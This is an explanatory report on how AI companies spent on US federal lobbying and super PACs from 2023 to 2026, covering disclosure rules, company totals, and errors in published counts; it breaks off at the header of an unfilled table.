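# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending in the United States, 2023 to 2025

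## How companies may spend money to influence US policy, and what they must disclose

The AI industry spends money on US politics in two main ways: companies pay lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and officials, and companies, investors and executives pay for campaigns that help or harm candidates. Both kinds of spending grew fast after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 1,332 people, or 11 percent of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2022, and 3,570, or 26 percent, did in 2025. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political network with $100 million to campaign against strict AI regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

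Public Citizen favours tighter regulation, and it counts AI lobbyists generously. It includes anyone whose filings mention AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once in a year, and these people also lobby on many other subjects. But it used the same method every year, so the growth is real even if the level is debatable.

Two federal laws govern this spending. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers contacts with federal officials. It requires disclosure but does not limit spending. The Federal Election Campaign Act covers elections and bans some payments and caps others.

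### The main spenders and the three state bills

Seven names recur in accounts of this spending. The last column shows how many lobbyists reported AI work for each in 2025.

| Spender | What it is | AI lobbyists, by Tanglis and O'Grady's count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models | 28 or fewer |
| Anthropic | Makes the Claude models; former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 | 28 or fewer |
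| Meta | Owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and builds its own AI models | 55 |
| Google | Runs the search engine and builds the Gemini models | 45 |
| Microsoft | Sells software and cloud computing, and was OpenAI's largest early investor | 63 |
| Nvidia | Designs most of the chips on which AI models train and run | 28 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and backs Leading the Future | 42 |

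Much of the conflict concerns state AI safety bills, which place duties on developers of the most capable models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, places similar duties on large developers. A company that dislikes such laws can oppose them state by state or ask Congress to preempt them by passing a federal law that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject.

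### Who must register as a lobbyist

A company's duty to register depends first on whether it employs a lobbyist, so it does not have to register merely because its executives talk to Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one "lobbying contact" for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on "lobbying activities" over any three months. A contact is a call, meeting, letter or email to a covered official about legislation, regulation, a federal programme or contract, or a Senate-confirmed appointment. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House employees and senior political appointees. Lobbying activities include both the contacts and the research and planning behind them.

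Low spending also exempts companies and lobbying firms from registering. Since January 2025, the exemption has applied to a company with its own lobbyists if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and to an outside lobbying firm for any client that pays it no more than $3,500. The earlier limits were $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). The limits rise with inflation every four years.

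These sums are trivial for a company the size of Google, so in practice registration depends on whether anyone counts as a lobbyist. The House guidance gives an example of how much this test can miss. One lawyer at a firm spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while her colleague spends 25 percent but never contacts anyone. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

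### What a quarterly report contains

A registered company files a lobbying report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Under each broad issue area, such as taxes or defence, it lists the specific issues and bill numbers, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. When it first lists a lobbyist, the company must also disclose any covered government post that person held in the previous 20 years. House guidance requires enough description, beyond a bill number, for an outsider to understand the client's interest. But the company need not disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, what change it wanted, or which senator its lobbyists met.

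The act, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), requires a company to list the issues it lobbied on by area, but to give only a single "good faith estimate" of its total lobbying expenses for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. No filing therefore shows what a company spent on AI or on any one bill. The company also doesn't have to track its spending by issue. It may estimate the total from the share of time its staff spend on lobbying, or report the whole budget of its Washington office plus whatever it spent on lobbying elsewhere.

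OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their lobbying totals are a fair measure of what they report spending on AI policy. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, competition, taxes and many other issues, so their totals are only an upper limit on the AI portion of their reported spending.

Adding a company's lobbying filings to those of the outside firms it hires counts some money twice. The company's total includes its payments to those firms, which report the same fees as income. The total also includes the part of its trade-association dues that goes to lobbying. A company with no lobbyists on its own staff files no report, so its spending appears only in the reports of the firms it hires.

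### What the reports leave out

State lobbying is the largest omission from federal reports for this subject, since the AI safety bills were state bills. The federal act covers only contacts with federal officials. Companies report what they spend in Sacramento or Albany in state filings, and each state has its own rules. However, a company may choose to use the tax code's definition of lobbying in its federal reports. Its total must then include state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, which means appeals to the public to press their representatives. Two companies that did the same things could therefore report different totals.

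Companies also do not have to report most public advertising as lobbying. In an example from the House guidance, a company hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must include the cost of the plan in its lobbying expenses, but not the fees for placing the advertisements.

Lobbying disclosures only partly cover strategic advice. If a registered company pays a former official to prepare its lobbyists for a meeting, it must include the fee in its reported total, but it doesn't have to name the adviser unless the adviser also meets the definition of a lobbyist. The total excludes fees for advice on public relations or general political strategy that doesn't support a planned contact with officials.

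The act does not explicitly exempt think-tank funding, but research counts as lobbying activity only if the researcher intends it, at the time of the work, for use in lobbying contacts. A grant for papers that anyone may read will seldom meet that condition. Testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding are not lobbying contacts, though the public can read them.

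Companies can also influence policy in venues the act does not cover. Tanglis and O'Grady point to the electricity market PJM Interconnection, which serves at least part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Data-centre companies lobby there through a stakeholder process that does not appear in lobbying data. Trade associations also make companies' influence harder to trace. When an association lobbies, the law treats the association as the client, and the filing names a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 in the quarter and helps to direct the work. Even then, the association can often list its members on its website instead.

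The House and Senate offices that receive lobbying reports can ask questions and refer suspected violations to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, but they cannot punish anyone. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000.

### Company PACs and the ban on corporate gifts

Companies that lobby heavily also tend to give heavily in elections. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 836 large firms between 2008 and 2025. It also found that donations rise before elections and lobbying rises when policymaking is busiest.

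The rules for election money are stricter. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, according to *Basics for Beginners* (2026), a workshop text from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. It may set up a political action committee (PAC) and pay its running costs, but the money the PAC gives to candidates must come from individuals. *Forming a Corporate Political Action Committee*, a memo from the law firm Venable, explains that the company may ask for voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each member of a "restricted class", which includes salaried employees with decision-making authority.

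The PAC can then give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $3,500 if it is too new or too small to qualify for the higher limit, according to the FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 2* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately. Contributions of this size are too small to decide a race, but they buy goodwill and perhaps a meeting.

### Super PACs and the two court decisions behind them

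A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not contribute to them or coordinate with them. Two court rulings in early 2010 made super PACs possible.

In *Citizens United v. FEC*, a nonprofit corporation wanted to show a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries and feared prosecution under the ban on corporate election spending. The Supreme Court struck down the ban for independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without being coordinated with any campaign. According to the FEC's summary, the Court reasoned that political speech keeps its protection when the speaker is a corporation, and that the government may restrict election money to prevent corruption, but independent spending does not corrupt. The Court left in place the ban on direct corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the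 disclosure rules. Five of the nine justices joined the ruling on spending and eight joined the ruling on disclosure, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on gifts to groups that only spend independently. The judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to these groups "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption". SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals, but the two rulings together let companies and unions give to such groups without limit as well. According to the FEC, the lower court had warned that nominally independent groups could sell access to politicians, and that wealthy donors could hide behind "dubious and misleading names". The appeals court upheld the reporting requirements to address these concerns.

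A super PAC may not contribute to candidates, so it may not coordinate its advertisements with them. According to the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, spending on an advertisement is coordinated if it happens in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, or at a candidate's request or suggestion. The FEC's test has three parts, which cover who paid, what the advertisement contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. An advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three, and it then becomes a contribution to the candidate.

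A super PAC must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. It names its donors in regular reports, but in odd-numbered years a committee on the ordinary schedule files only two, due by July 31 and January 31. A super PAC that began in August 2025, when Leading the Future was launched, would normally have had until the end of January 2026 to name its donors.

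### Advocacy nonprofits

An advocacy nonprofit is an organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It can lobby, run advertisements about issues and campaign for candidates, but it can lose its tax status if it campaigns too much. Critics complain that the Internal Revenue Service has never explained how it measures the amount of campaigning. Companies may give an advocacy nonprofit as much as they like. Its annual tax return is public but need not identify donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*.

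A nonprofit that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures must report them to the FEC and name anyone who gave more than $200 to further such spending. For years, an FEC rule limited this requirement to donors who gave for the particular expenditure being reported. Donors rarely earmarked their gifts that way, so the requirement had little effect. A district court struck down the rule in 2018, and an appeals court upheld that decision in August 2020, according to the FEC. Donors who give for a group's general work can still usually stay unnamed. So can donors behind an advertisement that praises or attacks a politician's record without calling for a vote, unless it runs on television or radio close to a federal election, when separate disclosure rules apply.

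### One dollar through each channel

Suppose that on August 1, 2025, Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, has a sum to spend that is above every reporting threshold.

If Larkfield spends a dollar on its own Washington lobbyists, it reports that dollar as part of a quarterly total due by October 20. The public can see Larkfield's name, the rounded total, the lobbyists' names and the bills they lobbied on, but not whether the dollar paid for lobbying on AI or on taxes.

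Larkfield's PAC cannot give the company's money to a candidate, but it can give money that a Larkfield manager contributes from her own funds. This is the most visible route because the PAC's reports show the manager's name and employer, as well as the candidate, date and amount of the PAC's contribution.

If Larkfield gives the dollar to a super PAC, the super PAC can buy an advertisement against a candidate. Viewers see a line saying that the super PAC paid for it, but they don't see Larkfield's name. Larkfield is named in the super PAC's next regular report, which anyone can search. In this case, that report may not arrive until January 31, 2026. Super PACs report more often in election years, but a gift made in the last days of a campaign still becomes public only after the vote.

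Last, Larkfield gives the dollar to an advocacy nonprofit for its general work. With an extension, the nonprofit could file its 2025 tax return as late as mid-November 2026, after the midterm elections. The public version will show how much the group raised without naming Larkfield. If the nonprofit passes the dollar on to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor. Every filing can be complete and lawful, yet a reader who uses them to trace the money behind an advertisement will get only as far as the nonprofit.

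## How much AI developers spent on federal lobbying

In mid-2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies and on money in politics. OpenAI hired its first in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and by the spring of 2026 it was spending $1.2 million a quarter on federal lobbying. Anthropic and Nvidia built up their lobbying operations over the same years. Spending has grown fastest at these newcomers, but companies that began lobbying earlier still account for most of it. Meta, which has had federal lobbyists since 2009, spent more than four times as much in 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

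### OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| Nvidia | about 0.60 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 2.55 |

OpenAI's quarterly lobbying reports for 2025 add up to $2.99 million, the same total as in Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. The website Ithildin lists $560,000, $620,000 and $920,000 for the first three quarters, and OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives $890,000 for the last. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are the sums of its quarterly reports on the filings website Legilist. For Nvidia, Issue One gives $640,000 in 2024, $4.95 million in 2025 and $6.19 million for the period since December 2022, which leaves about $600,000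 for 2023.

The 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a Financial Times report, which Digi.no summarised in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Nvidia's figure is the sum of Issue One's counts for the first quarter ($1.3 million, as cited by the advocacy group Tech Oversight) and the second ($1.25 million).

The 2023 column is a poor base for growth rates because OpenAI began lobbying late that year, and its $260,000 covers less than one quarter. The website PowerMap (2026) reports a seven-fold increase to $1.76 million in 2024, but that compares a few weeks with a full year. Comparing fourth quarters is fairer. OpenAI reported fourth-quarter spending of $260,000 in 2023, $510,000 in 2024 and $890,000 in 2025, so its spending roughly doubled in the first year and grew by about three-quarters in the second.

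Anthropic did not register until March 2024, so it filed no reports of its own for 2023. Its 2023 figure must therefore be what outside lobbying firms reported earning from it. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts this at $210,000, and other counts go up to $280,000.

Since then Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported spending $150,000 in the second quarter of 2024, $920,000 in the same quarter of 2025 and $1.97 million in that quarter of 2026. It outspent OpenAI in 2025 and in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) links the jump in early 2026 to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

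Nvidia's lobbying spending jumped in 2025 but has not kept growing as the two labs' has. The company spent $1.6 million in the first half of 2025, nearly five times what it spent in the same months of 2024 (Minkin, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*). It spent $1.9 million in the third quarter alone (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Its spending then fell to about $1.3 million a quarter in 2026, still roughly eight times its 2024 pace.

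These budgets pay for small teams. OpenAI listed four in-house lobbyists in its report for the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic (2026) listed seven in its first-quarter filing, including three new ones who had all previously worked in Congress. Both companies also hire outside firms. OpenAI had 15 contract lobbyists by mid-2024, up from three in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's global affairs department had 35 people at that time, but the company's later filing suggests that most of them would not count as lobbyists under federal law.

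### Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Meta's $26.29 million in 2025 was more than any other company in any industry spent on federal lobbying, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, another DeepLearning.AI article, which cites Bloomberg. The next table gives totals for the four large technology companies in millions of dollars. The 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft are calculated from the percentage changes Issue One reported.

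| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | slightly more than in 2025 | 17.89 | 4.4 in the first quarter |
| Alphabet | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 5.6 |

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Minkin counts $13.8 million in the first half of the year, and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives $5.8 million for the third quarter and $6.5 million for the fourth. Issue One describes the year's total as a record, about 8 percent above 2024. Some websites, including PowerMap, wrongly list Meta's $26.29 million as its total for 2024.

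Estimates of Alphabet's spending differ by source. For 2025, Issue One gives $16.62 million, while the Bloomberg figure is $13.1 million. The estimates also differ for the second quarter of 2026, when Issue One gives Alphabet $5.3 million and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives Google $3.57 million. The most likely reason is that Issue One includes other Alphabet companies that file their own reports, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. It probably isn't adding outside lobbying firms' income by mistake, since its total for OpenAI exactly matches OpenAI's own filings. Microsoft's figures differ in the same way, though by less.

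The newcomers' spending increases look larger in percentages than in dollars. OpenAI's spending rose about 70 percent in 2025, which added $1.2 million. Meta's rose only 8 percent, but that added about $1.9 million, and Alphabet's increase of nearly 12 percent added almost as much. Nvidia's budget, however, grew nearly eight-fold, adding $4.3 million, the largest increase among these companies in both percentage and dollar terms.

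Meta spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than the $19.6 million it spent in the same months of 2025. Axios counted $7.1 million in the first quarter and $5.99 million in the second, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the third. Meta remains the largest spender, but its lead over OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed. It spent more than five times as much as the two combined in the first half of 2025, and a little more than twice as much a year later.

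Meta spent only part of its lobbying money on AI, and its filings do not show how much. Even if that share was just a quarter in 2025, Meta would still have spent more on AI lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Counting organisations, lobbyists and fees

Company totals leave out AI lobbying by others, including hospitals, banks, record labels and trade associations. Three groups have tried to measure all AI lobbying. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts organisations whose filings name AI, and Truthout published OpenSecrets' analysis for 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady count lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds up the fees lobbying firms earned.

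| Count | Total for 2025 | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations (OpenSecrets) | 774 | Naming AI in a lobbying report |
| Organisations (Tanglis and O'Grady) | more than 1,000 | Naming AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles |
| Individual lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady) | 3,570 | The same, at least once in the year |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client (Tanglis and O'Grady) | 6,110 | The same, once for each client |
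| Fees to outside lobbying firms (Bloomberg Government) | almost $130 million | The whole fee on any report that contains a keyword |

All of these counts record only whether a lobbying report mentions AI, because the reports don't break down hours or dollars by issue. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026, for example, reports a single sum of $1.56 million for lobbying on issues that ranged from chip export controls and energy permits to children's online safety and the Census Bureau's budget. It lists the same seven people under all three of its broad issue areas. A count of AI lobbyists therefore includes people whose reports mention AI, whether they worked on it for an afternoon or the whole year.

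A lobbyist who mentions AI once therefore counts as much as one who works on it full time. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 28 AI lobbyists each for the American Hospital Association, Walmart and Nvidia in 2025, although AI is central to Nvidia's business and only one of many concerns for a hospital association. The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby, had the most, with 91.

The number of individual lobbyists who reported AI work rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. Annual growth slowed from 66 percent to 40 percent and then to 15 percent, even as OpenAI and Anthropic raised their lobbying budgets by larger dollar amounts than before. Most lobbyists likely to mention AI may already be doing so.

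Some of the earlier growth may also come from relabelling. A lobbyist who has worked on medical devices for years might now add AI to the description of the same work. Keenan Austin Reed, chief executive of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government, "Every client has AI embedded now." The yes-or-no test can't distinguish new lobbying from existing lobbying that now mentions AI. Tanglis and O'Grady also point out that a report on "energy infrastructure" may well concern data centres, but their search would miss it.

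A lobbyist hired by ten companies counts as one person but as ten lobbyist-client pairings. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,672 pairings in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025, a rise of 265 percent, while the number of individual lobbyists rose 168 percent. The average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 clients with an interest in AI to 1.7. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings in 2025. Universities, unions, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

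Issue One also counts lobbyists, but includes everyone a company pays to lobby on any subject. It found 89 for Meta in 2025, while Tanglis and O'Grady's study found 55 who reported lobbying on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had a total of 307 lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The total rose to 324 in the second quarter, when Alphabet went from 88 lobbyists to 111.

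### What the $130 million leaves out and lets in

Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in 2025 income for outside lobbying firms from reports that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or related terms, including "internet of things", "big data" and "smart glasses". The total includes some spending on other issues, because the search terms are broad and the whole fee counts even if AI is only one of the issues in a report. It also omits the salaries of companies' own lobbyists, and nobody has published a way to tell whether this omission is larger than the overcount.

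Comparisons that leave out in-house staff can reverse which organization appears to spend more on lobbying. In 2025, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which represents songwriters, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. But Anthropic relied mainly on its own employees, and its total lobbying spending that year was $3.13 million.

The figure for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also covers only outside lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that the firm paid them $1 million in 2025, up more than 220 percent, which implies about $300,000 in 2024. That is one of the year's largest increases, but the figure isn't comparable to the totals for OpenAI or Meta, which include spending on their own staff.

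All of these counts leave out some influence work. For example, the defence company TurbineOne gets help with its AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not public.

The Bloomberg Government series is most useful for its trend. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The newest figure does not continue this series. In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record reported for the end of that year. If both figures are right, the method must have changed in between, perhaps through a wider set of keywords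 or the inclusion of companies' own reports. Comparing $53 million with $37.2 million would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth.

Issue One's daily averages for technology companies' lobbying can't be compared directly because they count days differently. Issue One reported that eight companies spent nearly $330,000 a day in 2025, dividing the year's $71 million by the days on which Congress was in session. It later reported that a slightly different group spent more than $230,000 a day in the first half of 2026, dividing $41.8 million by all the days in those six months. Although the second average is lower, the companies and trade groups in the later analysis had increased their spending by 10 percent.

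### Counting the same money twice

Some published totals for AI companies are too high because they add outside firms' income to company totals that already include it. The mistake is easy to make because the filing form has one line for a lobbying firm's income and another for an organisation's expenses, and a database of every report naming Anthropic as the client will contain both.

Legis1, a legislative data site, put Anthropic's cumulative lobbying spending up to the third quarter of 2025 at $4.94 million, from 36 filings. Anthropic's own reports up to that point total $3.01 million, which is $1.93 million less. Anthropic filed its report for the second quarter of 2025 at $910,000 and then corrected it to $920,000, so counting both versions would account for $910,000 of the difference. The remaining $1.02 million is almost certainly the income of outside firms, since Anthropic itself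 had filed only 12 documents even by the spring of 2026.

The total should include fees only from 2023, because Anthropic filed nothing itself that year. With those fees included and nothing counted twice, Anthropic had spent about $3.2 million, so Legis1's figure is more than 50 percent too high.

The Washington Examiner seems to have made part of the same mistake. It says Anthropic spent $1.18 million and $1.1 million in the last two quarters of 2025, but the company reported $1.01 million and $840,000. Ithildin does the same openly for OpenAI, adding three outside firms' figures to the company's own $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025 to get $6.95 million.

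Double counting probably also explains the most widely cited recent total. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. It put their combined spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. The companies' own reports do not support the totals these figures imply for earlier periods.

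| Period | Implied by POGO | Sum of the companies' own totals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $4.7 million | $3.8 million | about 20 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.1 million | $4.4 million | about 40 percent |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | $29.5 million | $22.5 million | about 30 percent |

Outside firms' fees are about large enough to explain the gap between POGO's figure and the companies' own totals. POGO says that roughly half of its $37 million dates from 2026, which leaves about $18.5 million for 2024 and 2025. The three companies' own totals for those two years come to $14.2 million, about $4 million less. OpenAI's outside firms earned nearly $2 million through the end of 2025, and Anthropic's earned about $1 million in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia paid outside firms roughly $1 million in 2025, judging by Bloomberg Government's comparison of it with the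 Recording Industry Association of America. Together, these fees nearly match the difference. Because "roughly half" is imprecise, the match is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof.

The error affects the growth rate as well as the level. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the companies' own totals rose by about 15 percent, but POGO's implied totals rose by about 31 percent. If the extra money is outside fees, those fees grew faster than the budgets that contain them, so counting them twice exaggerates the rise. If double counting makes up the same share of the total in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, the three companies spent about $5.5 million that quarter, not $7.5 million.

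POGO's broader point still holds after the correction. With each expense counted only once, the three companies' combined spending rose from $3.1 million in 2024 to $11.1 million in 2025, and they spent another $8.3 million in the first half of 2026.

### How the sums compare with other spending

These are tiny amounts for companies of this size. The eight companies in Issue One's analysis spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The data-centre project that the Trump administration has promoted is priced at $500 billion, about 7,000 times as much. Nvidia, which had a market value of $4.4 trillion in early 2026 according to Bloomberg Government, spent about one dollar on lobbying in 2025 for every $900,000 of that value.

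Government contracts can also be far larger than the lobbying budgets of the companies that win them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, the Washington Examiner reported. Anthropic spent less than 2 percent of that maximum on all its lobbying in 2025.

Lobbying is cheap partly because it consists mostly of people's time, and even a large company can use only so many lobbyists. Election spending has no such limit. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PACs by April 2026. That is nearly three times what the eight companies spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

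These companies outspend the groups that oppose them in some of these debates. Organisations that lobby on AI risk, civil rights and the protection of democracy typically spend in the low six figures a year, according to the analysis in Truthout. At $250,000 a year, a group would need almost 12 years to spend what OpenAI spent in 2025, and more than a century to spend what Meta spent that year.

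## What the companies lobbied for

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies lobbied the federal government mainly about safety standards, AI chip exports, state AI laws, electricity for data centres, copyright and government purchasing. They largely agreed about electricity but disagreed sharply about chip exports and state laws. Lobbying reports do not include companies' positions, so evidence of those positions comes from letters, public submissions and statements to the press. Where only a lobbying report exists, any claim about what the company wanted is an inference.

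### How lobbying works on a legislator

Political scientists disagree about what lobbying money buys. In the exchange account, interest groups trade campaign contributions for a legislator's vote, or for the legislator's time and attention. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this account fits the evidence badly. Groups give most to legislators who already agree with them. The median PAC contribution is well under $1,000, which seems too little to buy much of a legislator's time. One careful study they review found that farm groups raised their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill, so any legislators who sold their votes did so for very little. Many think tanks also get meetings, although they have no campaign money to offer.

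Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to allies. A legislator cares about many issues but has staff for only a few. A lobbyist who drafts an amendment, supplies an analysis or finds out how colleagues plan to vote makes it easier to work on one of those issues, so the legislator does more of it. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant because the help is useful only if the legislator also puts in effort.

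Suppose a senator wants to pass bills on AI research, farm credit and veterans' health but has staff to pursue only one. If an AI company's lobbyists do half the work on the research bill, the senator will probably choose that one and set aside the other two, even though nobody has changed the senator's mind about any of them.

One of OpenAI's first outside lobbyists was Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper. Samp had worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and was founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the bills Samp's team listed include Heinrich's own CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers computing power and data.

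But the same facts fit the access account, since a former aide can get a meeting with an old employer more easily than a stranger can. OpenAI also hired the law firm Akin Gump in November 2023. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) names a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, who was then leading the Senate's work on AI, and a former adviser to the Republican House speaker Paul Ryan. These people could have helped allies with their bills, gotten their clients meetings, or both.

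Anthropic's choice of Ballard Partners in 2026 is easier to explain as buying access than as helping an ally short of staff. The firm has strong ties to the Trump administration, and Anthropic hired it days after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong Trump administration ties*. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, and they present their theory as a complement to the others.

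Lobbyists can also persuade with information, and AI companies have a lot of information that legislators lack. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that Congress was hearing mostly from people tied to the industry. The physicist Max Tegmark said that academics trying to be heard were like people trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

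*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities and others sent to federal agencies. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study counted citations in public documents, so it would miss what companies tell officials privately about their own models.

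### What the companies listed in their reports

The first filings were vague. Akin Gump registered to lobby for OpenAI on "legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence", and Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) listed only "artificial intelligence policy". Samp's team was more specific, and by early 2024 it had listed Heinrich's bill and three others, on deceptive AI in elections, risk management in federal agencies, and AI research and accountability.

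Andreessen Horowitz lobbied on cryptocurrency before it lobbied on AI. One registration in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* covers only digital assets and financial law, and a broader one also covers AI legislation and health care. The firm began listing the annual defence bill in the third quarter of 2023 and contacts with the National Security Council in the second quarter of 2024, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*. Even in mid-2025, the subjects Axios (2025) highlighted from the firm's report were digital assets and money-laundering rules.

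By the end of 2025, Anthropic's reports were much more detailed than OpenAI's. For the last quarter, Anthropic named the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports, and the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews of construction projects. It also listed AI safety, copyright and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards. For the same quarter, OpenAI listed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but named no bills. Both descriptions meet the form's requirements.

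Nvidia concentrated on chip exports. Its lobbying reports for the first and last quarters of 2025, as quoted by Quiver Quantitative, cover export rules, energy and research. Quiver Quantitative also shows that by the end of the year Nvidia was lobbying on the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported chips traceable. Meta's list of lobbying issues for the second quarter of 2025 was the broadest. According to Axios, it included AI, misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety.

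The table sets the subjects that reports named in 2025 beside the positions companies took in public.

| Subject | Who listed it in 2025 | Positions stated outside the reports |
|---|---|---|
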